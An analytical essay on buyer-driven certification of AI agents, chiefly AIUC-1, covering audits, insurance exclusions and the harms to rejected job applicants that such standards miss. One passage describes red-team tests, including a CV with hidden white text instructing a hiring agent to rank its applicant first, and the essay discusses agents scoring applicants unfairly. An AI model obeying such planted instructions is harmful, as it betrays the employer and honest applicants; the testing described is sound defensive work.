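# Which AI harms buyer-driven certification leaves unaddressed

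## What buyer-driven certification is and who an AI system can harm

Buyer-driven certification is certification that a company obtains mainly because its business customers ask for it. In the AI market, the company is usually the vendor of an AI system. The buyer is a bank, hospital, employer or public agency that wants some proof from an outsider before it connects the system to its own work. No law requires the vendor to get the certificate. The vendor pays for it and passes on what it can to buyers through its prices.

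In other sectors, certification often starts with regulators rather than buyers. In aerospace, nuclear power and medical devices, regulators set binding requirements and firms use certificates to show that they comply, as the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation explained in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023). The centre interviewed specialists from several sectors and found that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature. In AI, private certificates are spreading before much of the binding law has taken effect. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) notes that the European Union has postponed some of its AI Act's most demanding obligations until 2027 and 2028.

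A standard is a written set of requirements. In an audit, someone from outside the company compares its documents, records and sometimes its product with those requirements. If they match, a certifying body issues a certificate, a dated statement that a named system or organization met the standard. In accreditation, a higher body examines the auditors and approves them for this work. Careless auditors can certify a system that fails a demanding standard, and even careful auditors check only what the standard contains.

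### From the questionnaire to the insurance policy

Suppose a small vendor has built an AI agent that screens job applicants. An AI agent is a program that receives a goal and then plans and acts on its own, using other software as tools. This one reads applications, scores the applicants, books interviews for the best and sends the rest a rejection. The vendor's first big customer is a home-care company that hires several hundred carers a year. Both companies are invented, but the steps that follow are the real ones for AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025.

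The sale stalls at a security questionnaire, in which the home-care company's procurement staff ask where the vendor stores applicants' files, who can open them, and whether hidden text in a CV could change its score. Enterprise buyers increasingly include AI requirements in their vendor evaluations, according to *What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026), written by a manager at Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited. The vendor could answer each customer separately, but a certificate would cover much of every questionnaire. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser judges that demand from buyers would be a vendor's clearest reason to pursue one.

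The vendor then sets the certificate's scope, meaning which product it will cover. Sigman writes that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, but the choice is theirs. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so, as Zeltser points out, the vendor also decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows to include with it. The screening vendor might submit the component that scores applications and leave out the one that sends rejections. A buyer would notice the omission by reading the scope statement, but not by seeing only a badge on a website.

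The vendor also picks its auditor. Besides Schellman, the British Standards Institution (BSI) offers to audit the policies and procedures around the agent, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The accounting firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation.

AIUC's own staff collect the vendor's policies, technical documentation and testing procedures as evidence, list the gaps, and help the vendor close them, for example by updating a policy or building a missing safeguard. AIUC's testers then try to make the agent invent facts, leak data, misuse its tools, or obey instructions planted in the material it reads, which is called prompt injection. For the screening agent, a tester might submit a CV with white text on a white background that orders the agent to rank this applicant first. An agent that the accounting firm KPMG (2026) put through the process underwent more than 900 technical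 tests. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI to auditors, describes thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents.

Finally, the auditor weighs the evidence and writes the report, and AIUC issues the certificate. Sigman puts the whole process at four to eight weeks for most organizations; Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a certified vendor's guide, puts it at up to ten. The certificate is valid for 12 months but lapses unless AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months. The vendor can list it in a public registry maintained by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, and attach it to the next questionnaire. Zeltser advises buyers to also ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

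AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents, which vendors qualify for through its certificate. The commentary *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the company has raised $40 million for this idea, and argues that an underwriter who prices data leaks and invented facts disciplines vendors faster than any framework document. The argument has some merit, because an insurer that certifies carelessly pays for it in claims. AIUC's founders give the same reason when answering the worry that one company writes the rules, runs the tests and profits from the policy. However, this discipline covers only losses that someone can turn into a claim.

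### Who writes the rules and who approves the auditors

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two nongovernmental bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so certification covers an organization's procedures, not the behavior of a particular product. A certified company has assigned responsibility for AI, assessed the risks, documented its decisions and arranged to respond to problems. CEPA notes that these steps do not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that Gemini is free from bias.

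Private certification bodies, not ISO, do the audits, first reviewing the management system's documents and design and then its operation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains that the certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Certifiers must meet a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules on their competence and impartiality (ISO/IEC, 2025). National accreditation bodies then approve them. The American body, ANAB, granted its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in September 2024, according to Sensiba. The British body, UKAS, approved BSI in January 2026, and BSI also holds approval from ANAB and the Dutch body, RvA.

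SOC 2 is technically an accountant's report, not a certificate. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria, and licensed accountants examine a service company's controls over its customers' data and sign an opinion. Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA, interviewed in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, says the level of assurance is comparable to that of a financial statement audit. She objects to the "SOC certification" badges that some software firms promise because the reports vary so much. A report may cover security alone or all five of the AICPA's categories, which are security, confidentiality, privacy, processing integrity and availability. State licensing, professional standards and peer review between accounting firms serve the purpose that accreditation serves for ISO/IEC 42001.

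AIUC-1 has the shortest chain of the three because AIUC both writes the standard and accredits the auditors, with no outside body above it. Zeltser therefore concludes that the word "standard" rests on the company's own authority. According to Schellman, though, the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the nonprofit research organization MITRE helped AIUC draft the standard.

These certifications differ in uptake. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘Fast and Easy’ Threaten SOC Credibility* describes SOC examinations as among the most popular of their type, and Pawlicki calls SOC 2 a "market imperative" for companies that handle other firms' data. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, though those of AWS, Google and Microsoft cover only parts of their AI operations. AIUC-1 is new enough that vendors still announce each certificate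 as a first of some kind. In May 2026 Fieldguide, which already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report, became the first AI platform for audit and advisory work to earn AIUC-1. In August KPMG became the first of the Big Four accounting firms to do so. KPMG's agent interviews the firm's own professionals to collect their expertise, and Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that the certificate was evidence of rigor but gave no immunity from risk. In November the software company BlackLine described itself as the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate, according to Bramwell (2026) in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*.

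In October 2026 the AICPA and the startup AIUC announced an offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 for AI agents, which The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) explains for accounting firms. The partners are still piloting it, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). If the pilot succeeds, AIUC-1 will have the backing of an established profession for the first time.

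The partners call their product the first comprehensive, independent review of "business risk" from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). This launch language doesn't establish what the auditors will test, but it accurately describes the customer's concern.

### Who stands to lose

A bad screening agent can harm the home-care company. If the agent leaks applicants' files, the company faces complaints, perhaps action by a regulator, and cleanup costs. If it follows a planted instruction, the company interviews the wrong people. If it breaks down in a busy month, shifts go unfilled. But the company has a contract with the vendor. It can insist on a certificate before it signs, and later it can claim damages or refuse to renew.

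The home-care company's clients are consumers, private people who deal with a business that uses AI. Suppose the agent credits an applicant with a qualification they lack, and nobody catches the mistake. An elderly client may then get a carer who cannot manage the medication. The client has never heard of the vendor and probably does not know that the agent exists. Still, the client or their family can complain, sue or move to a competitor, which will hurt the company.

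The applicants are decision subjects, people an AI system helps make decisions about. If the agent marks down anyone with a gap in employment, it will turn away capable people who spent years raising children or recovering from an illness, and each of them will lose a possible wage. Rejected applicants have no contract with the vendor or the employer and can seldom find out how they were scored. The employer learns little either, because it still fills its vacancies and never sees how the people it rejected would have done the job. An agent could pass every test for leaks and planted instructions and still behave like this.

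An AI system can also harm bystanders, who neither bought it nor applied for a job. For example, if a CV lists a former manager's name and telephone number as a reference, a leak exposes her details along with the applicant's. Rejected applicants and bystanders are both third parties, meaning anyone harmed who has no contract with the vendor or the buyer.

An AI system can also harm the public at large. If most employers in a region rent the same screening agent, one quirk in its scoring can shut the same people out of the whole local labor market, and taxpayers pay part of the cost, even though no single employer did anything unusual.

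AIUC does consider people other than the buyer. Its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, endorses a list of risks that includes "conduct risk", the danger that a financial firm mistreats its customers, and "correlated behavior", where many firms' systems err together. AIUC-1 also has a domain named Society, which Sigman describes as guardrails against cyberattacks, misuse and threats to national security. A skewed labor market is a different kind of public harm from these.

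Of all these parties, only the buyer can make the sale depend on a certificate, but the others may benefit too. Encryption that protects the home-care company from bad publicity also keeps an applicant's address private, and a company that fears losing clients has reason to want an agent that reads qualifications correctly. The question is which harms fall outside this overlap between the buyer's interests and everyone else's, why, and which public mechanisms could address them.

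### The case for private certification

Without any outside check, buyers cannot tell a careful vendor from one that only claims to be careful. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares this to George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot judge quality discount every seller's claims, so no seller has a reason to invest in quality. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to be more successful financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good. Voluntary disclosure is a poor remedy because a vendor that documents its system's weaknesses exposes them to plaintiffs and competitors. The paper advocates a certificate based on real-world outcomes, which it says no existing scheme provides in full. But its diagnosis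 also supports certification in general, and a bad vendor that loses sales to a better one has fewer chances to harm people.

Private bodies can also revise their rules quickly. Sensiba reports that AIUC updates its standard every quarter in response to new research and real incidents, whereas a legislature may need years to amend a statute. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software, told CEPA that rigid regimes such as the EU's struggle to keep pace with the technology and that standards gave his firm structure in the meantime. Synthesia has an interest in light regulation, but the EU's own postponements support his point about timing.

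Buyer-driven certification also brings expert scrutiny to AI products. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, AI developers rarely let outsiders check whether their proprietary software is reliable, secure and free from harmful bias. A vendor that wants a certificate opens its documents and product to specialists without a court order. According to Schellman, the AIUC-1 Consortium includes more than 60 security leaders from Fortune 500 companies. Few public agencies could assemble such a group for a single product category.

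Private certificates can also be used across borders. The United States relies on existing laws, state rules and voluntary guidance, Britain on its existing regulators, and Singapore on voluntary testing, so a vendor selling in all three has no single public approval to show. The requirements for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate are the same in every country, and a home-care company in Leeds can rely on one an accredited auditor issued to a vendor in Toronto. The cost of auditors and consultants falls hardest on small vendors, as CEPA concedes, but a separate inspection in every country would presumably cost them more.

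CDEI suggested in 2023 that binding rules could cover safety and robustness while voluntary certificates covered matters such as fairness and explainability. Rejected applicants' main protection from the screening agent would then be a certificate that only employers can demand.

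## Why a buyer pays to prevent some harms and not others

An employer that can demand a certificate will mostly ask for protections worth their price to the employer. A rejected applicant's lost wages are an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction. The employer may still end up bearing some of that loss, and its share largely determines what it will pay to prevent.

### The arithmetic of one control

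This model is an illustration with made-up figures. A control is any measure that makes a harm less likely, such as a regular test of whether the home-care company's screening agent marks down applicants with gaps in employment. The control costs c a year and cuts the yearly chance of the harm by Δp. When the harm happens, the buyer loses B and other people lose T. The buyer also bears a share s of T, called the pass-through share, through lawsuits, fines, refunds or lost business.

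The buyer wants the control if c < Δp(B + sT).

Everyone together, the buyer included, gains from it if c < Δp(B + T).

Suppose testing a hiring system for bias costs a company $10,000 a year and lowers the chance of a biased year of hiring by 2 percentage points. A biased year costs the company $50,000 in bad publicity and repeated recruitment, and costs wrongly rejected applicants $2 million in wages. If the company has to bear 5% of the applicants' losses, it loses another $100,000, or $150,000 in all. Lowering the chance of that loss by 2 percentage points is worth $3,000 to the company, so it doesn't buy the test. For the company and the applicants together, the test is worth 2% of $2.05 million, which is $41,000, about four times its cost.

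| Pass-through share | Yearly worth of the control to the buyer | Does the buyer pay $10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | No |
| 5% | $3,000 | No |
| 22.5% | $10,000 | Breaks even |
| 50% | $21,000 | Yes |
| 100% | $41,000 | Yes |

The company breaks even once a year of bias costs it $500,000, because 2% of that is $10,000. It already loses $50,000 in such a year, so it would have to bear another $450,000, or 22.5% of the applicants' $2 million in losses.

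The same calculation applies to encryption, which protects applicants as well as the company. Suppose encryption costs as much as the bias test and reduces the risk by the same amount, and a leak would cost the company $600,000 in cleanup and lost contracts. Encryption is then worth $12,000 a year to the company, so the company buys it even if it never has to cover anyone else's losses.

Certification also spreads costs. A vendor can run one bias test on a product it sells to many employers. If four of them share the $10,000 cost, each pays $2,500 for something worth $3,000 to it, so the vendor can sell the test. This is an advantage over employers bargaining one by one, but it works only for controls the vendor can build or run once. The cost of having a person reread every rejected application, for example, grows with each new customer.

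The model assumes that the buyer knows what a control achieves. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) drops that assumption. A credence good is one whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it, like a car repair or a legal opinion. In the paper's model, one of two firms can sell a more reliable but slower and costlier AI product and buy a truthful certificate for it, which only some users understand. Suppose the extra reliability is worth $10 to a user and the slowness costs $2. If one user in ten understands the certificate, users value the extra reliability at only $1 on average, less than the $2 they lose to slowness. Both firms may then sell the less reliable product, even though total welfare would be higher if one of them sold the more reliable one.

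Corporate procurement teams presumably read certificates better than households do, so this problem is probably milder among business buyers. But even a buyer who understands a certificate perfectly rewards only the quality it benefits from. Zhang and colleagues stress that certification and liability are not interchangeable for a similar reason. Certification works through what users know, while liability makes poor quality more expensive to sell.

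### Why so little of the loss comes back

The elderly client who gets an unqualified carer can take her fees elsewhere, but a rejected applicant pays no fees and so has none to withdraw. The company would suffer if good carers stopped applying, but they would first have to learn how the agent treats people like them.

Many victims also can't tell who harmed them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate this problem from that of a defendant who can't pay. Earlier writers had lumped the two together. If only one applicant in ten can discover that the agent caused the rejection, and each of them recovers their full loss, the pass-through share is 10%, however rich or well insured the company is.

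Contract terms lower the share further. Vendors cap their liability, which shifts the remaining risk to the businesses that use their systems and then to consumers, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. The home-care company's service agreement might disclaim responsibility for software errors, or require clients to take each dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. How far such terms hold up varies by place, but they discourage claims even where a court would strike them down.

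Losses can also be spread too thinly to sue over. If the $2 million falls evenly on 1,000 applicants, each loses $2,000, less than a lawyer would charge to argue the case. A group action solves this if the law allows one and somebody organizes it.

Even a victim who wins in court may find that the company can't pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000, since either would take everything. If the home-care company has $300,000 in assets, a biased year can't cost it more than that, so the test is worth at most $6,000 to the company, even if courts award the applicants their full losses.

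Shavell found that firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause take too little care and also enter risky businesses they would avoid if they had to bear the whole loss. For example, a utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage. A small vendor selling a screening agent to hundreds of employers is in a similar position.

The liability rule that courts apply can reduce this problem. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, and a control only makes payment less likely. Under the negligence rule, a company that took proper care owes nothing. Suppose that the chance of a biased year is 5% without the test and 3% with it, and that a court would accept the test as proper care. Under strict liability, the test saves our $300,000 company $6,000 a year. Under negligence, it saves $13,500. Without the test,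 the company has a 5% chance of losing everything, which costs it $15,000 a year on average. With the test, it has only a 3% chance of its own $50,000 loss, which costs $1,500 a year on average, so it now buys the test. Shavell proved more generally that the negligence rule induces proper care from some parties who would take too little under strict liability. The rule has this effect only if applicants can find out what happened and sue.

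### Insurance and the AI exclusions

Liability insurance could give a small firm more reason to account for the full loss it might cause, because the policy pays claims far beyond the firm's own assets. But small firms have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 in assets who insures against a $100,000 loss spends 70% of the premium covering losses he would never have had to pay.

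Governments sometimes make such insurance compulsory, and Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) analyzes when this helps. Take a person with $100,000 in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he expects to pay $1,000. If he must buy $500,000 of coverage, the premium is $5,000. If the insurer can see his precautions, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves him $500 in premiums, whereas without insurance it would reduce his expected payment by only $100. If the insurer can't see his precautions, coverage usually makes him less careful, because the insurer pays for his mistakes.

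The strongest economic argument for combining a certificate with an insurance policy, as AIUC does, is that the underwriter can charge less to vendors that do well on audits and repeated tests. It needs those results because it can't watch a vendor's engineers at work. Liability insurance also pays third parties, so in principle an underwriter has a reason to prevent harm to people whom buyers ignore. But if rejected job applicants rarely file claims, the underwriter gains no more than the employer does from testing a hiring tool for bias.

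Insurers have shaped safety before. CSIS notes that fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and that state and local governments turn private model codes into law. Massachusetts made car liability insurance compulsory in 1927, and nearly every other state followed. Car insurers later funded the institute whose crash tests influence vehicle design. Cars are the closer parallel to screening agents because a driver's victims are often strangers. In the case of cars, the law supported the insurance market by requiring coverage.

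With AI, many insurers have so far moved in the other direction. Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses from it by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers worry that one fault can produce thousands of claims at once, for example when a miscalibrated camera system on a production line passes an entire defective batch. They also have little loss history for setting prices.

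In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy forms and is unrelated to the standards body ISO, published wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI. The forms took effect in January 2026, and the broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which relays a Financial Times story. Berkley's proposed exclusion would have applied to any claim resulting from any use of AI. By April 2026, Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway had also filed to adopt the standard forms or their own equivalents, according to Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL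 policies*.

State regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to a report in The Information cited by CSIS. Trades Coverage, a licensed insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions through July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force, up from none in mid-2025. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, writes that under the broadest form, a contractor who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise ordinary job could lose coverage for a later claim. He adds that no state-licensed insurer offered a product to restore the excluded coverage, whereas businesses could already buy separate cyber policies when insurers excluded hacking losses. In October, John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as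 Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

A smaller group of insurers is selling explicit AI coverage. CFC added it to seven product lines in June 2026, Munich Re insures an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and Beazley asks about AI governance before it offers coverage. CSIS puts the limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer, well below the largest claims. Even OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million in coverage.

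The exclusions matter here because general liability policies pay for harm to outsiders. Shavell's analysis implies that their effect depends on the size of the business. A large company that loses coverage must pay claims itself, which may make it more careful than it was under a policy that didn't take its AI use into account. A small company can't pay more than it owns, so losing coverage gives it little extra reason to be careful, and its victims lose the insurer's money. Some businesses may stop using the AI system, which would prevent harm but also end uses that were worth the risk. This is why CSIS complains that insurers are "regulating by withdrawal".

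### Can markets price the rest?

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) hope for a different outcome in *AI Governance through Markets*, arguing that insurance, auditing, procurement rules and investors' due diligence can turn AI risk into financial risk, which companies already know how to manage. Large firms hesitate to adopt AI because they can't measure what might go wrong, which creates a market for services that reduce that uncertainty. Tomei and colleagues value an investment at its expected return minus a penalty that grows with the variability of the return and the investor's aversion to risk. A risk-averse buyer will therefore pay somewhat more for a control than the average loss it prevents. In the home-care example, this would lower the break-even share below 22.5%.

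Tomei and colleagues' evidence from commercial property is a favorable case for the mechanism. When insurers raised premiums in areas prone to natural disasters, owners put on new roofs to get better rates. But the owner of a leaking building suffers most of the damage, whereas the harm from a screening agent's rejections falls mainly on the applicants rather than the buyer. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that expected return leaves out externalities unless somebody adds them to the calculation, and they do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

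Both sides cite cyber insurance as a precedent. Tomei and colleagues credit it with rewarding companies for better defenses. CSIS says that underwriters' demands determined corporate cybersecurity in practice, but also that in some 20 years the market never developed a way to verify those defenses, so insurers priced risk without controlling it. These judgments are hard to reconcile. Perhaps insurers' questionnaires improved the defenses a customer could easily document, such as buying a security product, but did less for those an insurer would have had to inspect. A technical audit like AIUC's would close some of that gap.

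Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that insurers can't price AI risk until the law establishes who is liable, which only governments can do. That claim is too strong. CFC and Munich Re already sell coverage while much of the law is unsettled, and Hadfield and Freedman themselves note that existing accident law applies to AI developers. It is easier to defend the narrower point that insurers' prices leave out harms that never lead to claims. Hadfield and Freedman also warn that voluntary schemes can weaken political support for binding rules by giving the appearance of accountability. Freedman runs Fathom, an organization that promotes licensed verification of AI, so he has a stake in an alternative to voluntary schemes.

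The historical examples suggest that liability isn't the only factor. American railroads agreed on time zones, track gauges and signals through a private body, and private groups coordinated the internet's technical rules. The internet groups did not manage to deal with harmful content, which was outside their original purpose.

*Private regulation, public policy, and the perils of adverse ontological selection* (Grabs, Auld and Cashore, 2020), a review of research on private rules, gives the general reason. Private rules work well for coordination problems, in which everyone gains by doing what the others do. A railroad that keeps its own time only confuses its passengers, so it has reason to adopt the shared time without being forced to. In a cooperation problem, each participant has to give something up and does better by letting others make the sacrifice, so members tend to shirk.

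A shared AI certificate solves a coordination problem, because it spares vendors and buyers a separate questionnaire for every sale. Getting employers to test their hiring agents for fairness is harder. Suppose ten employers in a town share a reputation. Each test costs the employer $10,000 and saves all ten employers $1,200 each in public distrust. If all ten test, each gets back $12,000, for a net gain of $2,000. But any one of them can skip the test, save $10,000 and lose only $1,200. Membership schemes that expel cheats can sometimes enforce an agreement to test. If the applicants' losses never reach any employer, the employers gain nothing as a group by testing, so they have no shared interest in such an agreement.

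Grabs and colleagues also give reasons to distrust the simple model used so far, which belongs to one of five schools they describe and assumes that firms calculate costs and benefits with fixed aims. Researchers in another school, who study learning, expect firms that talk with critics and experts to change what they want, so a buyer might come to care about applicants without being made to. Those who study political conflicts over certification were cautiously hopeful at first but grew more critical as they watched schemes over time. Those who study supply chains point out that powerful buyers can make their suppliers pay for certification while keeping any price premium for themselves. Researchers in each school tend to define the problem in terms that suit their theory, so the model's predictions need checking against what happened in older markets.

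Even if the buyer bore every dollar of loss, somebody would still have to decide what counts as a loss to other people (T). For example, if unbroken careers predict who stays in a job, they would have to decide whether an agent that prefers applicants with unbroken careers causes a loss to a parent. They would also have to decide how large a difference between groups should fail a test. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a "technical deficit", in which legislatures struggle to turn broad goals into technical requirements quickly enough. It also describes a "democratic deficit", in which industry writes the requirements and so makes choices about values that should belong to publicly accountable bodies. It proposes that governments set the outcomes and license competing private regulators to achieve them.

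The democratic deficit is especially serious in buyer-driven certification, where vendors, customers and auditors decide what a test must show. Rejected applicants, for instance, have no seat in the consortium of security leaders behind AIUC-1. Public law doesn't automatically solve the problem. Hadfield and Clark, one of whom works at Anthropic, observe that almost all government efforts to regulate AI have also relied on outside standards bodies for the technical detail.

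### Three predictions

Retailers have relied on private certificates for food, timber and clothing for decades, and they had to make the same cost comparison as the home-care company. The model leads to three predictions about what those certificates achieved.

Private rules should protect outsiders when their loss quickly becomes the buyer's. Contaminated food is a good test because the victim is the supermarket's own customer, usually falls ill within days, and can sometimes trace the illness to a product. Supermarkets should therefore want strict checks on food plants. If outbreaks are as common at certified plants as at comparable uncertified ones, then either less of the customers' loss reaches the supermarket than it seems, or the auditors aren't providing the strict checks that supermarkets want.

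Buyers are also likely to protect outsiders when campaigns over the harm threaten the buyers' own sales. People who live in a forest have no contract with a furniture chain on another continent, but protesters outside its shops can drive away customers. Protection is therefore likely to be strongest for the forests and harms that activists watch, and to weaken when their attention moves elsewhere.

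Under this model, private rules would do hardly anything for outsiders when nobody traces, publicizes or sues over the harm. A clothing brand loses little when a supplier's workers go unpaid, unless a union or reporter tells its customers, so certified factories would improve mainly on the abuses that shoppers hear about. Most applicants whom a screening agent wrongly rejects are like workers whose mistreatment goes unreported. If certified companies reduce these harms anyway, the model is wrong about what motivates buyers, and the researchers who expect firms to learn new aims have the better theory.

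## What the AI standards written for buyers require

If buyers pay mainly to prevent losses they would bear themselves, the standards they ask for should cover leaks and hijacked agents in detail and rejected applicants only briefly. AIUC-1 is a good test of this because its full text is public. In July 2026 the Financial Stability Board was consulting on how financial firms should adopt AI, and AIUC attached the standard's July 15 release to its reply.

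The release contains 51 active requirements in six groups: 8 on data and privacy, 10 on security, 12 on safety, 4 on reliability, 15 on accountability and 2 on society. This balance fits the membership of the AIUC-1 Consortium, which KPMG says includes more than 250 security chiefs and other security leaders from Fortune 1000 companies.

Each requirement is a sentence or two long, followed by controls of two strengths, "should" and "may". D003, for example, requires a vendor to restrict what its agent does with other software. Limiting the number of transactions is a "should" control, while having a person approve sensitive operations is a "may" control, which AIUC's letter describes as supplemental. Five whole requirements are also optional: flagging risky outputs for human review (C007), monitoring AI risks (C008), letting users stop or redirect the agent (C009), running a quality management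 system (E013) and documenting how the system works (E017).

### Whom AIUC-1 protects

The table sorts the 51 requirements by the people who benefit most directly.

| Who benefits most directly | Requirements | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor and the buyer, through their systems, secrets and business data | A002, A004, A005, A008, B001–B010, D003, D004, E009, E010 | 18 |
| Anyone whose personal data the agent handles | A001, A003, A006, E001, E005, E011 | 6 |
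| People who use the agent or read its output | C003, C004, C006, C009–C011, D001, D002, E002, E003, E016 | 11 |
| Owners of intellectual property and possible victims of attacks | A007, F001, F002 | 3 |
| Whoever the vendor's own risk list and procedures take into account | C001, C002, C005, C007, C008, C012, E004, E006, E008, E012, E013, E015, E017 | 13 |
| Decision subjects in particular | None | 0 |

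The sorting takes judgment. Tests for planted instructions (B001) are in the top row because a hijacked hiring agent embarrasses the employer, but honest applicants are also harmed when the agent ranks a cheat's CV above theirs. C003 and C010, which mention bias, are the best candidates for the empty row.

The requirements protect outsiders best on personal data, where an applicant's interests align with the buyer's. A006 requires vendors to stop personal data from leaking through the agent's outputs and logs, whoever the data belongs to, so it covers a former manager whose phone number appears on an applicant's CV. A003 limits the agent to the data its task needs. E001 requires a plan for security breaches that covers notification, including reports to regulators where privacy laws require them.

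The plans for other failures are narrower. E002 covers harmful outputs that cause "significant customer harm", and E003 covers invented facts that cause "substantial customer financial loss". AIUC doesn't define "customer" in the release. In A005, which keeps one customer's data from its competitors, the customers are clearly businesses. For a shopping chatbot, the word could include consumers, but it can hardly include someone the home-care company turned down for a job. Wrongful rejections would therefore not trigger either plan, however many there were. Neither plan includes reporting to regulators, which E001 lists among its controls.

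The release often uses the phrase "third party", but mostly for the outside testers, lawyers and software suppliers who work with the vendor. A007, on intellectual property, is the only place where the phrase refers to outsiders whose rights the vendor must respect.

### Biased statements and biased decisions

C003 requires safeguards against harmful outputs, including bias. One of its two "should" controls is a content filter that catches biased statements along with angry or deceptive ones, and the other restricts risky advice. Monitoring for discriminatory patterns and checking outputs for fairness are "may" controls.

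A filter that checks a hiring agent's outputs one at a time can miss unequal treatment of applicants. In a made-up example, an agent scores 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom have a gap in employment. It invites 240 of the 800 without a gap (30%) and 30 of the 200 with one (15%). Every rejection letter is polite, so the filter would pass them all. To find the difference, someone has to compare the two rates or send the agent pairs of CVs that are identical except for the gap.

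C010 goes further than C003 by requiring outside experts to test for harmful outputs, including bias, at least every three months. The vendor bases the scope and method on its own risk classification and on industry benchmarks. AIUC's example is ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless sentences about minority groups. An agent that never writes an insult could do well on such a test and still invite one group to interview half as often as another. A careful tester might run the paired CVs anyway, but no control requires it.

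An employer could close this gap. C012, which AIUC titles "customer-defined risk", requires quarterly outside tests of additional risks that the vendor has put on its risk list. If the home-care company feared a discrimination suit, it could ask the vendor to list unequal rejection rates, and C012 would then require tests for them. This is probably the best protection an applicant can get from AIUC-1, but it depends on the employer expecting to bear some of the loss.

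Rules about updates have a similar weakness. E004 requires formal approval for important changes to the system, and AIUC's example of an important effect is a 10% shift in test performance. Suppose 5% of applicants have foreign qualifications, and a small rewording of the agent's instructions triples its error rate for them, from 10% to 30%. Overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, far below that 10%.

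### The requirements that do protect outsiders

Copyright and trademark owners have their own requirement, A007, which fits the previous section's argument because they often find out about copying and can afford to sue. However, its only "should" control is to document the protections the underlying AI model's provider offers, such as a promise to pay infringement claims. Filters that detect copied material are a "may" control. A promise to pay claims protects the buyer's budget and helps the owner mainly by ensuring that someone solvent can pay.

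The two Society requirements address harms to the widest public, with F001 covering cyberattacks and F002 covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both require vendors to "implement or document" guardrails. The only "should" control is the test results of the foundation-model developer, the company that built the general model underneath the agent. Detecting and blocking malicious requests are "may" controls. Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* warns buyers that documentation alone can satisfy requirements in the Safety and Society groups, and advises them to ask what testing supports it.

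A twenty-person company selling a hiring agent has good reason to leave bioweapons tests to the model's developer, which has the staff and facilities for them. But the vendor then adds tools, data and instructions that the developer never saw. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that an assessment of the foundation model alone can't establish whether the finished system is under proper control. AIUC-1 accordingly requires tests of the agent itself for hijacking and data leaks, but it relies on the developer's results for attacks on the public.

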